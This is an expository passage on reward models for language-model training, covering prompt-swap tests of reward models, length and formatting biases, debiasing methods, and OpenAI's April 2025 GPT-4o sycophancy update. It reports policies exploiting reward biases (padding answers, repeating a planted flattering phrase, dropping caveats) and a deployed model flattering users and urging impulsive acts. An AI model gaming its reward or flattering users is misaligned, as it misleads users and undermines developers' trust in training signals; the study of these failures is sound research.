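Wang and colleagues justify the new dataset mostly by its breadth. People were using chatbots for harder and more varied work, while existing public datasets had few difficult coding tasks and little material in languages other than English. Judging such answers takes specialists, so they required raters to have degrees for science questions, software experience for code, and fluency for other languages. These are good reasons to find better raters, but not to collect preferences instead of separate scores.

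The raters' guidelines still describe the five scores. They also include a checkbox for answers that miss a specific requirement of the prompt, which is the closest thing to a responsiveness label in the HelpSteer series. If a user asks for a table and gets a bulleted list, raters should treat this as a failure to follow instructions rather than a formatting problem. But the failure still lowers the correctness score, which also covers factual errors.

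Reward models trained on overall preferences performed well, scoring as high as 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, both harder tests than RewardBench. Each score was roughly 10 points above the best previously reported result. A developer who wants the most accurate reward model for a given budget could reasonably conclude that it is better to spend it on more preference pairs and better raters than on extra ratings for each answer.

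The same experiments also show that an overall preference can hide sensitivity to length. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with one that contains a deliberate error, and includes longer versions of both. The reward model trained on the English data chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual data, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so sensitivity to length depends heavily on the comparisons used in training.

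Code is a clearer case of mixed criteria. Raters had to consider whether a program worked, had enough comments and followed good coding style. A reward model trained only on these comparisons scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's coding problems, where only correctness counts, while one trained only on the science and technology comparisons scored 68.5%. Wang and colleagues think the attention to style may explain the poor result. Rewarding comments and style is still reasonable, since both matter in real software.

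### UltraFeedback's instruction-following score

UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset that used no human raters, scores instruction-following separately. According to Wang and colleagues, it has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a short rationale for each score.

This separates two things that HelpSteer combines. The egg guide could lose points for instruction-following because it doesn't cover eggs from the fridge, but keep full marks for truthfulness if its times are right for room-temperature eggs. None of the four scores covers the quality of the writing, though, so a developer who wanted to compare responsiveness with general quality would have a separate score only for responsiveness. The helpfulness score still overlaps with both.

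Developers can also lose the distinction between responsiveness and general quality by combining scores that were collected separately. One widely used version of UltraFeedback averages each answer's four scores and treats the answer with the highest average as the winner. An answer that scores three points lower than another on instruction-following can therefore tie with it by scoring one point higher on each of the other three attributes.

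Wang and colleagues note in the HelpSteer3 paper that GPT-4, as a rater, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. If GPT-4 also prefers a certain style, that preference could affect all four scores.

### ArmoRM's 19 scores

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, combines many such attributes. It gives each answer 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and instruction-following, and a second small network decides how much each should count. For prompt x and answer y, the final reward is

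g₁(x)s₁(x, y) + g₂(x)s₂(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)s₁₉(x, y),

where each s is an attribute score and each g is its weight. The weights depend only on the prompt. ArmoRM can therefore care more about correctness for a tax question than for a wedding toast, but it has to use the same weights for both answers to the toast. This is more flexible than a fixed formula, and in principle a developer can inspect the 19 scores to see why an answer did well.

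That only works if the scores measure different things. A 2026 analysis of ArmoRM's scores for 1,600 answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset found a rank correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness. ArmoRM's 19 scores fell into roughly five independent groups. HelpSteer2's figure is also 0.943, but it comes from people's ratings, whereas the ArmoRM figure comes from a model's scores on a single dataset.

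ArmoRM's correlations can't show whether raters have a halo effect, because the model may have learned them from people who repeated one impression across attributes or from answers in which the qualities really did occur together. The model may also be better at telling attributes apart than its scores on these answers indicate.

The analysis then tested this on HelpSteer2 pairs whose human ratings differed by at least two points on one attribute and by no more than one point on the others. On pairs that differed in verbosity, ArmoRM's verbosity score was higher for the more verbose answer 95% of the time. Its helpfulness score matched the human ratings on only 67% of the pairs that differed in helpfulness, and its correctness score on 65% of those that differed in correctness. Some of these mismatches may come from mistaken human ratings. Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation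 of 0.943, so answers that differ clearly in one but not the other are rare, and a mistaken rating can make an ordinary pair look like one of them.

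## Reward models shown the wrong prompt

A reward model can predict raters' choices well and still make little use of the prompt. One way to check is to score the same two answers with a different prompt and see whether the gap between their rewards changes.

Suppose a reward model scores the six-minute answer 1 point above the guide to boiling eggs. A researcher replaces the egg question with "Can I deduct my home office from my taxes?" and scores the same two answers again. If the six-minute answer still leads by 1 point, its original lead probably had little to do with the egg question. If the guide now scores higher, the original lead must have depended on the prompt.

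### Gaps that stayed near their original values

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025), Mao, Xu and colleagues ran this test on QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model with strong benchmark results. They took pairs of answers from two datasets that its developers had used for training, and calculated the gap between the two answers' rewards, first with the pair's own prompt and then with prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps varied from one random prompt to another but centred near their original values. For many pairs, the reward model would therefore score the same answer higher almost regardless of what the user had asked.

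The Bradley–Terry loss allows a reward model to ignore the prompt, because it depends only on the size of the gap between the two answers' scores, not on what caused it. Most preference datasets include a given pair of answers with only one prompt, so no label shows that their ranking should reverse under another. A model that ignored the prompt could therefore reach a very low training loss, but it would do badly on new prompts where the ranking should be different.

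Regression on ratings also allows a model to ignore the prompt, because each answer normally has ratings for only one prompt. But neither method forces a model to do so, and if the prompt helps to predict the labels, a model that uses it will usually fit them better. So we can see how a reward model could end up like QRM-Llama3-8B, but not how common such models are.

### Splitting the gap in two

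To measure the problem, Mao and colleagues treat the score as the sum used earlier for the egg answers, a(x, y) + b(y). They call a(x, y) the prompt-related reward and b(y) the prompt-free reward. Each reward gap is then the sum of a prompt-related gap and a prompt-free gap.

In the slides for the paper, Mao and colleagues explain the two parts by asking which answer the reward model would favour if the prompt were unknown, and how much extra preference information the prompt then provides.

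Many splits would add up to the full reward, since adding 5 to one part and subtracting 5 from the other leaves the total unchanged. Mao and colleagues narrow the choice with conditions from information theory. They imagine drawing a random preference label from each part, from the full reward, and from the reward model's average preference over prompts. A label from the prompt-related part should carry no information about the average preference. A label from the prompt-free part should carry exactly as much information about the average preference as about the full reward, so that it contains no information about particular prompts.

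These two conditions still permit a useless answer. If the prompt-related gap is infinitely large and the prompt-free gap is infinitely negative for every pair, each label is the same across all pairs and carries no information. Mao and colleagues therefore also require the prompt-related label to be as uncertain as possible across the dataset, which for a label with two possible values means a 50% chance of each.

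They prove that one simple rule meets all these requirements. Write g(x) for the reward gap under prompt x, and w(x) for the weight of that prompt, with the weights adding up to 1. The prompt-free gap d is the number for which

Σ w(x) σ(g(x) − d) = 1/2.

Once d has gone, in other words, the remaining gaps favour neither answer on average over the prompts.

Suppose the reward gap between two answers is 2.9 under one prompt and 1.1 under another, and the prompts are equally weighted. The prompt-free gap is 2.0, which leaves prompt-related gaps of +0.9 and −0.9. These correspond to preferences for the first answer of 71% and 29%, which average 50%. The first answer scores higher under both prompts, but most of its lead doesn't depend on the prompt.

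With more prompts there is usually no such shortcut, but a binary search finds d quickly, because the average preference always falls as d rises. If all scores lie between 0 and 5, d must lie between −5 and 5. For the two prompts above, the search starts at the midpoint, 0, where the average preference is 85%, so d must be higher. At 2.5 it is 40%, so d must be lower, and at 1.25 it is 65%, so d must be higher again. Each step halves the range, and the search converges on 2.0. This method doesn't need a second reward model, but it needs scores for both answers under every prompt in the sample.

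### Why not take the average gap?

For two equally weighted prompts, d is the average of the gaps, but in general it isn't. Mao and colleagues use an extreme example to explain why they avoid averages. One answer scores 1,000,000 on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest. A second answer scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. The first answer averages 1,000 and the second just under 1, yet the second is better on 99.9% of prompts. The condition above gives a prompt-free gap of about 1 in favour of the second answer, because a preference can't exceed 100% and so a huge gap on a rare prompt has little influence.

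With this choice, the prompt-free gaps for different pairs may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose that, under three equally weighted prompts, answer A leads B by 10, 0 and 0, and B leads C by 0, 10 and 0. A then leads C by 10, 10 and 0. The prompt-free gaps are about 1.1 for A over B, 1.1 for B over C, and 8.9 for A over C. No set of single scores for the three answers could produce those gaps. The method can help sort training pairs, but a developer would need another way to get a general-quality score for each answer.

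### Which prompts count

The result also depends on the weights. In theory, each prompt should be weighted by how likely it is to have produced these two answers. A developer who generated the answers with her own language model can calculate this likelihood from the model's word probabilities. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight p and divide the remaining weight equally among the randomly chosen prompts.

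The prompt-free gap depends heavily on p. Suppose the gap is 2.9 with the original prompt and 1.1 with a random one. With equal weights, the prompt-free gap is 2.0. If the original prompt gets 90% of the weight, the prompt-free gap rises to about 2.75, leaving a prompt-related gap of only 0.15. If the original prompt gets all the weight, the whole 2.9 counts as prompt-free, even if the reward model would reverse its ranking under every other prompt. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate. They reason that without another relevant prompt to compare, nothing confirms that the preference depends on the prompt.

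Exact weights would often give nearly the same result. A language model is very unlikely to write the six-minute answer in reply to a question about tax, so a random tax prompt would get a weight close to zero and the egg prompt would get nearly all the weight. A prompt-free gap therefore depends partly on the reward model and partly on the comparison the researcher chose.

### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

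Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which pairs to train on. At each step, they take a batch of pairs and calculate the prompt-free gap for each, which is the chosen answer's prompt-free score minus the rejected answer's. They train on the pairs with gaps below a threshold and return the rest to the dataset to be reconsidered later, up to a limit. Because the gaps change as the model learns, they also update the threshold. They use a clustering method to divide each batch into low and high gaps, and set the threshold to a running average of the boundaries between the two groups.

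The reasoning is that the ordinary loss can fall when either the prompt-free part or the prompt-dependent part of the reward gap grows. If a pair's prompt-free gap is already large and positive, more training on it may only strengthen a preference that ignores the prompt. If the prompt-free gap is negative, training should help whether it weakens that preference or teaches the model more about the prompt.

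Suppose the current reward model gives the egg guide a prompt-free lead of 2 for its polish. If a rater chose the six-minute answer, the label has a prompt-free gap of −2 and goes into training at once. If the rater chose the guide, the gap is +2 and the label probably waits. The rule therefore favours labels that contradict the model's current prompt-free scores, which is useful if the raters noticed the fridge and harmful if they clicked on the wrong answer.

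Mao and colleagues first tried the rule on two datasets altered to encourage preferences that ignore the prompt. Both came from SHP, a collection of preferences based on Reddit posts. The reward model started from a small language model with a billion parameters.

In the first, the longer answer was the chosen one in 80% of pairs. Ordinary training quickly produced a large preference for longer answers regardless of the prompt. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6% after ordinary training and 55.8% with the new rule. The improvement is several times the variation between training runs, but both models did poorly, since guessing would score 50%. On the benchmark's harder chat questions, they scored 30% and 31%, well below chance.

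For the second dataset, Mao and colleagues copied half of the original pairs, added an instruction to each copied prompt to make the response as long or as short as possible, and reversed the label. If raters had originally chosen the longer answer, the new prompt asked for the shortest possible response and the shorter answer became the winner. A reward model has to use the prompt to get both versions right. Ordinary training scored 52.0% on RewardBench with the original pairs alone and 46.4% with the mixture. The new rule scored 51.6% on the mixture, avoiding nearly all of the drop. RewardBench doesn't show whether the model learned to follow the length instruction. The paper's plots suggest that it did to some extent, because both the original and the reversed pairs ended up with gaps that were mainly prompt-related.

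They then trained larger reward models on ordinary preference data, using 300,000 pairs from the public RLHFlow collection and, separately, SHP. They compared their rule with standard Bradley–Terry training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds mismatched answers to the training data.

| Training data and starting model | Ordinary training | RRM | Mao and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
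| RLHFlow, Mistral 7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| SHP, Llama 3 8B | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| SHP, Mistral 7B | 55% | 58% | 64% |

These are average RewardBench accuracies over three training runs, which differed by at most a few points. For the first row, the rule raised accuracy from 67% to 81% on safety and from 78% to 89% on reasoning.

Reward models trained with the new rule also chose better chatbot answers. Mao and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference system. They had Llama 3 8B write 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The win rate, corrected for length, was 35.8% with ordinary training, 41.1% with RRM and 44.7% with the new rule. When they used the reward models for DPO training instead, the new rule's advantage over RRM was only about one point, which is within the variation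 between runs.

The gains over ordinary training are large and consistent, but it isn't clear that the split caused them. A pair with a small prompt-free gap often has a small total gap too, so the gains may come from training more on pairs that the model finds difficult, which is an established technique. Mao and colleagues mention this simpler approach but don't compare their method with it. If it scored almost as well, the prompt-free gap would add little. Nvidia's reward models have scored above 91% on the same benchmark, so we also don't know how much the rule would help a strong model.

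The other main limitation is that the method assumes the two parts add together. Mao and colleagues accept that this may not be true of every reward model, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score. They checked one alternative, an artificial reward that multiplied the prompt-related part by the answer's length. Their method, which still assumed addition, gave lower prompt-free gaps to most of the pairs in which the chosen answer was shorter. The rule would therefore still have favoured the right pairs for correcting a length bias, although the estimated gaps were wrong.

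### Mathematics solutions without the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that judge mathematics solutions by removing the question instead of replacing it. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and they learn from correctness labels instead of preferences. The study covered four models from the Skywork and RLHFlow families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on problems ranging from primary-school arithmetic in GSM8K to competition questions in OlympiadBench.

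With 32 solutions to each question, removing the question changed the scores less than removing half of the solution's steps did. It also changed a reward model's ranking of the solutions the least.

Removing the question had little effect on accuracy either. Xu and colleagues had a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters write several solutions to each problem, and kept the one that the smallest Skywork reward model scored highest. Without selection, average accuracy over four test sets was 64.4%. Choosing from 16 solutions raised it to 66.5% when the reward model saw the question and 66.1% when it didn't. With only four solutions, the figures were 66.2% and 65.3%, so removing the question halved the gain. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, selection worked slightly better without the question at all three sample sizes, though the largest difference was only nine problems.

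These reward models don't ignore the question, although this result seems like strong evidence that they do. Replacing the question with one from another problem changed the scores more than removing it did, and changing the numbers in the original question changed them most, especially on GSM8K. A reward model that ignored the question would have given the same scores each time. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models check whether the text is consistent and don't really understand the problem, but that check would still involve comparing the solution with the question when there is one.

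A more likely reason that removing the prompt has so little effect is that a mathematics solution usually repeats the question. If it begins "Tom has 12 apples and gives away 5", the reader already knows most of what the user asked. The guide to boiling eggs, by contrast, gives no clue that the user mentioned a fridge. The mathematics solutions that a reward model compares also tend to address the right problem and differ in their working. They hardly vary in responsiveness, so the model can rank them well by checking the steps.

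### Generic and wrong prompts in Poolwise

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tried a wider set of substitutions in *Poolwise*, which is mainly about using reward models to choose training data. They scored answers from HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 under the original prompts, a generic instruction such as "Please respond.", and four prompts that belonged to other answers. Their main tests used six public reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including ArmoRM.

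The HelpSteer test used 378 prompts with four answers each. All six models scored answers much lower under the wrong prompts, by an average of between 1.2 and 4.0 standard deviations of the original scores. An answer scored higher with its own prompt than with any of the four others at least 88% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A control on HelpSteer2 replaced the answers with a single polite reply with no substance. The original prompt then gave the highest score only about 20% of the time, so the penalty comes from the mismatch between prompt and answer.

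These results don't contradict Mao and colleagues' finding, because a reward gap doesn't show changes that affect both answers equally. If the tax question lowers the scores of the six-minute answer and the guide by 3 points each, the mismatch has affected the reward model's scores, but the gap stays the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski make this point about tests that use gaps, including Mao and colleagues'.

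They also measured how well score differences between answers to the same prompt matched differences in people's helpfulness ratings. In the table below, 0.39 means an answer rated one standard deviation more helpful than another scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on average.

| Reward model | Original prompt | Generic prompt | Wrong prompts | Average fall in score under wrong prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
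| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 3.45 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 | 3.05 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| ArmoRM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 3.95 |
| URM | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 | 2.63 |
| DPA | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 3.57 |

Under the wrong prompts, every model's scores lost at least half of their relationship with people's ratings. The first three columns would be identical if the gaps had not changed. For three models the relationship reversed, so the answers people had found more helpful got lower scores. This may be because an answer that closely fits its own request looks especially out of place under another, while a vague answer could fit almost any request.

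ArmoRM and DPA kept some of the relationship, but the documented training data for both includes HelpSteer ratings, so earlier exposure to the answers may partly explain this. Tulu 3's documented training data doesn't include those ratings, and it still kept more than a third of the relationship. It also had by far the smallest fall in score. On HelpSteer2 it kept about three quarters of the relationship (0.23 compared with 0.30), while the older Skywork model kept about an eighth (0.06 compared with 0.46). Reward models evidently differ widely in how much they use the prompt, so QRM-Llama3-8B may not be typical. Its different result could also come from the data, because Mao and colleagues tested it on pairs from its own training sets.

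Another of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's measures could lead a researcher to overestimate how much a model uses the prompt. It is the share of the variation in scores that lies between prompts instead of between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer this share was between 45% and 65% for the 18 models they tested, and 26% for people's ratings. It remained large when every answer came with the same generic instruction, presumably because answers to one prompt have a subject and a level of difficulty in common. But the models' scores lost most of their agreement with people's ratings about which prompts had the better answers. For the six main models, that correlation fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

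*Poolwise* also partly tests whether the Bradley–Terry loss is to blame. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on the same 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, some with the Bradley–Terry loss and some with regression on the ratings. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, wrong prompts lowered scores by about 2.0 standard deviations after Bradley–Terry training and about 2.8 after regression. Part of that difference may come from the unit of measurement, because Bradley–Terry scores varied more between prompts and so had a larger standard deviation. Either way, the Bradley–Terry models had learned to use the prompt.

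### Bias or real quality

Mao and colleagues call a large prompt-free gap a prejudice, which it sometimes is, as when a reward model has simply learned to favour length. But much of general quality would also appear in this test as a prompt-free gap. A clear explanation should beat a garbled one for almost any request, so a good reward model should score it higher even without the prompt.

A reward model can also be right to leave the gap between two answers' scores unchanged when the prompt is swapped. Suppose both answers say six minutes, but one is badly written. They are equally responsive, so the whole gap should come from the writing, and replacing the prompt with a question about tax gives no reason to change it. On a dataset full of such pairs, most of the gaps would not depend on the prompt, even for an excellent reward model.

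The right gap is also hard to determine when neither answer is useful. In one of the earlier splits, the six-minute answer was 3 points ahead on responsiveness and 2 behind on general quality. Under the tax question, its advantage in responsiveness disappears, so the additive model puts the guide 2 points ahead. Yet someone with a tax question might reasonably give both answers the lowest possible mark, because even well-written advice about eggs doesn't help her. On that view, quality should be multiplied by responsiveness, and the right gap is zero. Raters don't normally see pairs like this, so the training data doesn't establish which view is right, and the reward model's scores are extrapolations. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski raise a similar concern about their generic prompts, which may be unlike anything in the models' training data.

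A better replacement prompt would make the other answer the right one. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, does this by pairing each of four answers in different styles with a prompt written to suit it. In one example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one goes with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. A fixed preference for either style will therefore be wrong for some of the prompts. Skywork V2, the first model in the table above, averaged 70.0 on this benchmark, and an older Skywork model averaged 64.7. A low score here is much easier to interpret than an unchanged gap under a random prompt, because each prompt has a right answer. However, the requested style is explicit in the prompts, so the benchmark is a weaker test of how models handle details like the fridge.

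Another test keeps the prompt and changes the answer. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the chosen answer to neutralise features such as formatting, length or tone while preserving its content, then measures how much the reward gap changes and whether the rejected answer now scores higher. If turning the guide's table into plain sentences wiped out its lead, the lead came from the table. This comes closer to testing for bias than a prompt swap does, but someone still has to judge which features are superficial. A table of egg times is easier to use than a paragraph with the same numbers, so a user might be right to prefer it.

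A prompt swap is still informative despite these objections. If a reward model ranks two answers in the same order by the same margin whatever the prompt, its success on that pair is no evidence that it can judge responsiveness, whether it relied on a bias, on good prose, or on clues to the original question in the answers. A developer can check for this without collecting new labels, and should probably look at each answer's score as well as the gap between them, since the gap alone would not have shown the large falls that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found. To find out whether the prompt-free part should stay in the reward, the developer would need people to judge how well the answers are written separately from whether they did what the user asked.

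## What training does with a reward that mixes the two

A reward model that gives some weight to polish can still rank most pairs of answers correctly, so the mixture may look harmless on a test set. It matters more in training, which favours the highest-scoring answers, because those tend to have unusually large amounts of whatever the reward measures, including polish.

### Choosing the best of 16

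The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, in which a developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose responsiveness and general quality vary independently among a chatbot's answers, each with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that

reward = 0.6 × responsiveness + 0.8 × general quality.

The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the reward also has a standard deviation of 1. The more responsive of two random answers gets the higher reward about 70% of the time, which matches the raters' rate in the earlier majority-vote example.

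The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The reward has a correlation of 0.6 with responsiveness, so the chosen answer's expected responsiveness is 0.6 × 1.77, or 1.06. Rewarding responsiveness alone would have given 1.77, so the mixture makes expected responsiveness 0.71 standard deviations lower. The loss would be 0.23 with two answers to choose from and 1.13 with 256, so it grows as the developer optimises harder against the same reward.

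The result also depends on how the two qualities vary. If their correlation is ρ and general quality has a standard deviation of s, the expected responsiveness of the best of 16 is

1.77 × (0.6 + 0.8ρs) / √(0.36 + 0.64s² + 0.96ρs).

| Relationship between the two qualities | Gain in responsiveness | Gain in general quality |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal spread | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
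| Correlation of −0.5 | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| Independent, quality varies twice as much | 0.62 | 3.31 |

If scores for responsiveness and general quality have equal spreads and a correlation below −0.75, choosing the answer with the highest reward would make answers less responsive than choosing at random. A correlation that negative is unlikely across all prompts, but the two qualities can conflict on a particular prompt. If a user wants a one-line answer, for example, every heading and table makes the answer less responsive.

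In the last row, quality is easier to improve than responsiveness. If a chatbot's answers differ a lot in layout and tone but nearly all overlook the fridge, the reward can select for little except style.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example above, this raises average responsiveness by 0.6/β and average quality by 0.8/β. If quality varies twice as much, its gain becomes 3.2/β, more than five times the gain in responsiveness. Real responsiveness also has a ceiling, since an answer can't do more than everything the user asked, whereas a policy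 can usually add another table.

### Longer answers

Researchers have measured length better than any other part of this mixture because a program can count words. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack contains votes from a technical question site, and RLCD contains conversations with preferences produced by a language model.

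| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

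Singhal and colleagues estimated the share of the reward gain not due to length by grouping answers into 20-token length bands and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. The 2% figure for WebGPT is rough because hardly any answers had similar lengths before and after training. The share was 15% with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The WebGPT labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. Training the policy on those scores then more than doubled the length of its answers.

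The length-only reward was highest at a chosen target length and fell as answers got longer or shorter. It did about as well as the learned rewards, which seems to suggest that the reward models had learned little of value. But the win rates came from language models that imitated human raters, and these models may favour long answers too. Length alone doesn't fully explain the wins either. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the answers to WebGPT questions were longer than those from the length-only policy but won only 48% of the time. They suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful.

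Balancing the data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

### Removing length from the reward

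Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. ODIN gives each answer a length score and a quality score, and learns to predict raters' choices from the sum of the two. Extra terms in the loss push the length score's correlation with the number of tokens towards 1 and the quality score's correlation towards 0. Another term encourages the two scores to use different features of the model's internal representation. The developer then trains the policy on the quality score alone.

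On a test set of human preferences, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In a small study with eight student raters, policies trained with ODIN also did better than ordinary policies whose responses were of similar length.

However, when raters had preferred the shorter answer, ODIN scored it higher only 45% of the time, up from 39% for the ordinary reward model. When they had preferred the longer answer, ODIN scored it higher 82% of the time. This may be because ODIN removes the correlation between length and reward across answers to many different prompts, which can be zero even if the model still favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem with another published correction. It reduced the average size of the overall correlation on one test set from 0.32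 to 0.04, but four of the five reward models then favoured shorter answers among those to the same prompt.

ODIN resembles a scheme with separate scores for responsiveness and general quality, but it depends on a property that a program can count. According to the paper, a developer needs a label for every score except one. The remaining score contains everything else that predicts raters' choices, so ODIN's quality score still mixes responsiveness with clear prose and a confident tone. Isolating responsiveness in the same way would require labels for general quality, which no program can produce by counting tokens.

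### Removing several biases at once

More recent methods can handle features that are harder to count. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) penalise a reward model when its scores are distributed differently for answers with and without a given feature. In one test, they added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. After training with an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. The best version of their correction reduced this to 20% of prompts.

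Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a small classifier to detect a bias from the reward model's internal state, and train the reward model to make the bias harder to detect. The method can correct for length and flattery together, though each correction is then somewhat weaker. On pairs where they had added flattery to the worse answer, an ordinary reward model was right 82.6% of the time. Accuracy was 88.6% when they corrected for flattery alone and 84.4% when they corrected for both.

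In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only the last layer of a finished reward model. They prepare corrections for features such as length, formatting, confidence and emoji, then apply the ones that seem to affect scores most on a new set of answers. They trained two small chatbots with the original and edited versions of one reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results.

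| Chatbot and reward | Quality, out of 10 | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

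For Qwen, the original reward added 57 words to answers but barely improved their quality. For Llama, the edited reward improved quality as much as the original did, with less padding and less sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. The quality score covers the whole answer, so these results don't show whether the chatbots became more responsive.

All three methods need a list of biases. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training the reward model to keep only the information that helps predict preferences. That should filter out accidental patterns, but if raters favour polished answers, polish helps predict their choices and the model would tend to keep it. Some biases are also hard to separate from an answer's substance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward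 models favour the writing styles of particular language models, and argues that a simple correction can't remove this kind of preference because its sources vary with the prompt.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with an ordinary reward model, both alone and with penalties on length. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the share of TriviaQA's factual questions the chatbot answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%, while the confidence it expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither figure, so the penalty caused both changes. One likely reason is that hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so training for brevity removes caveats first.

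They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the test includes the true reward. This is because the outcome depends partly on which chatbot the developer trains, and a fixed set of answers doesn't contain that information. They recommend trying each correction on at least two different chatbots and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that its correction had removed one bias without causing another.

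### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

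The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

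A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer and users' ratings add 2. If the ratings make up 30% of the total, flattery still loses 0.1 points (−0.7 + 0.6). At 40% it gains 0.2 (−0.6 + 0.8), so training starts to encourage it. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights. Its tests on users before a release also looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so a model that had learned to please users could do well in those tests.

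This resembles the mixture of responsiveness and polish in that one total combined different reasons for liking an answer, and training optimized the easier one. But flattery differs from general quality because it depends on the prompt, such as the plan a user wants praised. If a researcher swapped the prompt, a reward for flattery would mostly disappear, while a reward for clear prose would mostly remain. Flattery can even look responsive, since a user who asks for reassurance and gets it has, in a sense, got what she asked for. Separate scores for responsiveness and general quality might therefore have missed the problem. The incident is better evidence about the dangers of combining rewards than about polish in particular.

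Careful instructions to raters may not prevent such a mixture either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gave a language model Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, then fitted a reward model to the language model's preferences. The reward model still favoured sycophancy. Because it had a separate weight for this trait, the researchers could see the problem and reduce it by penalising sycophancy directly.

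### Three possible outcomes

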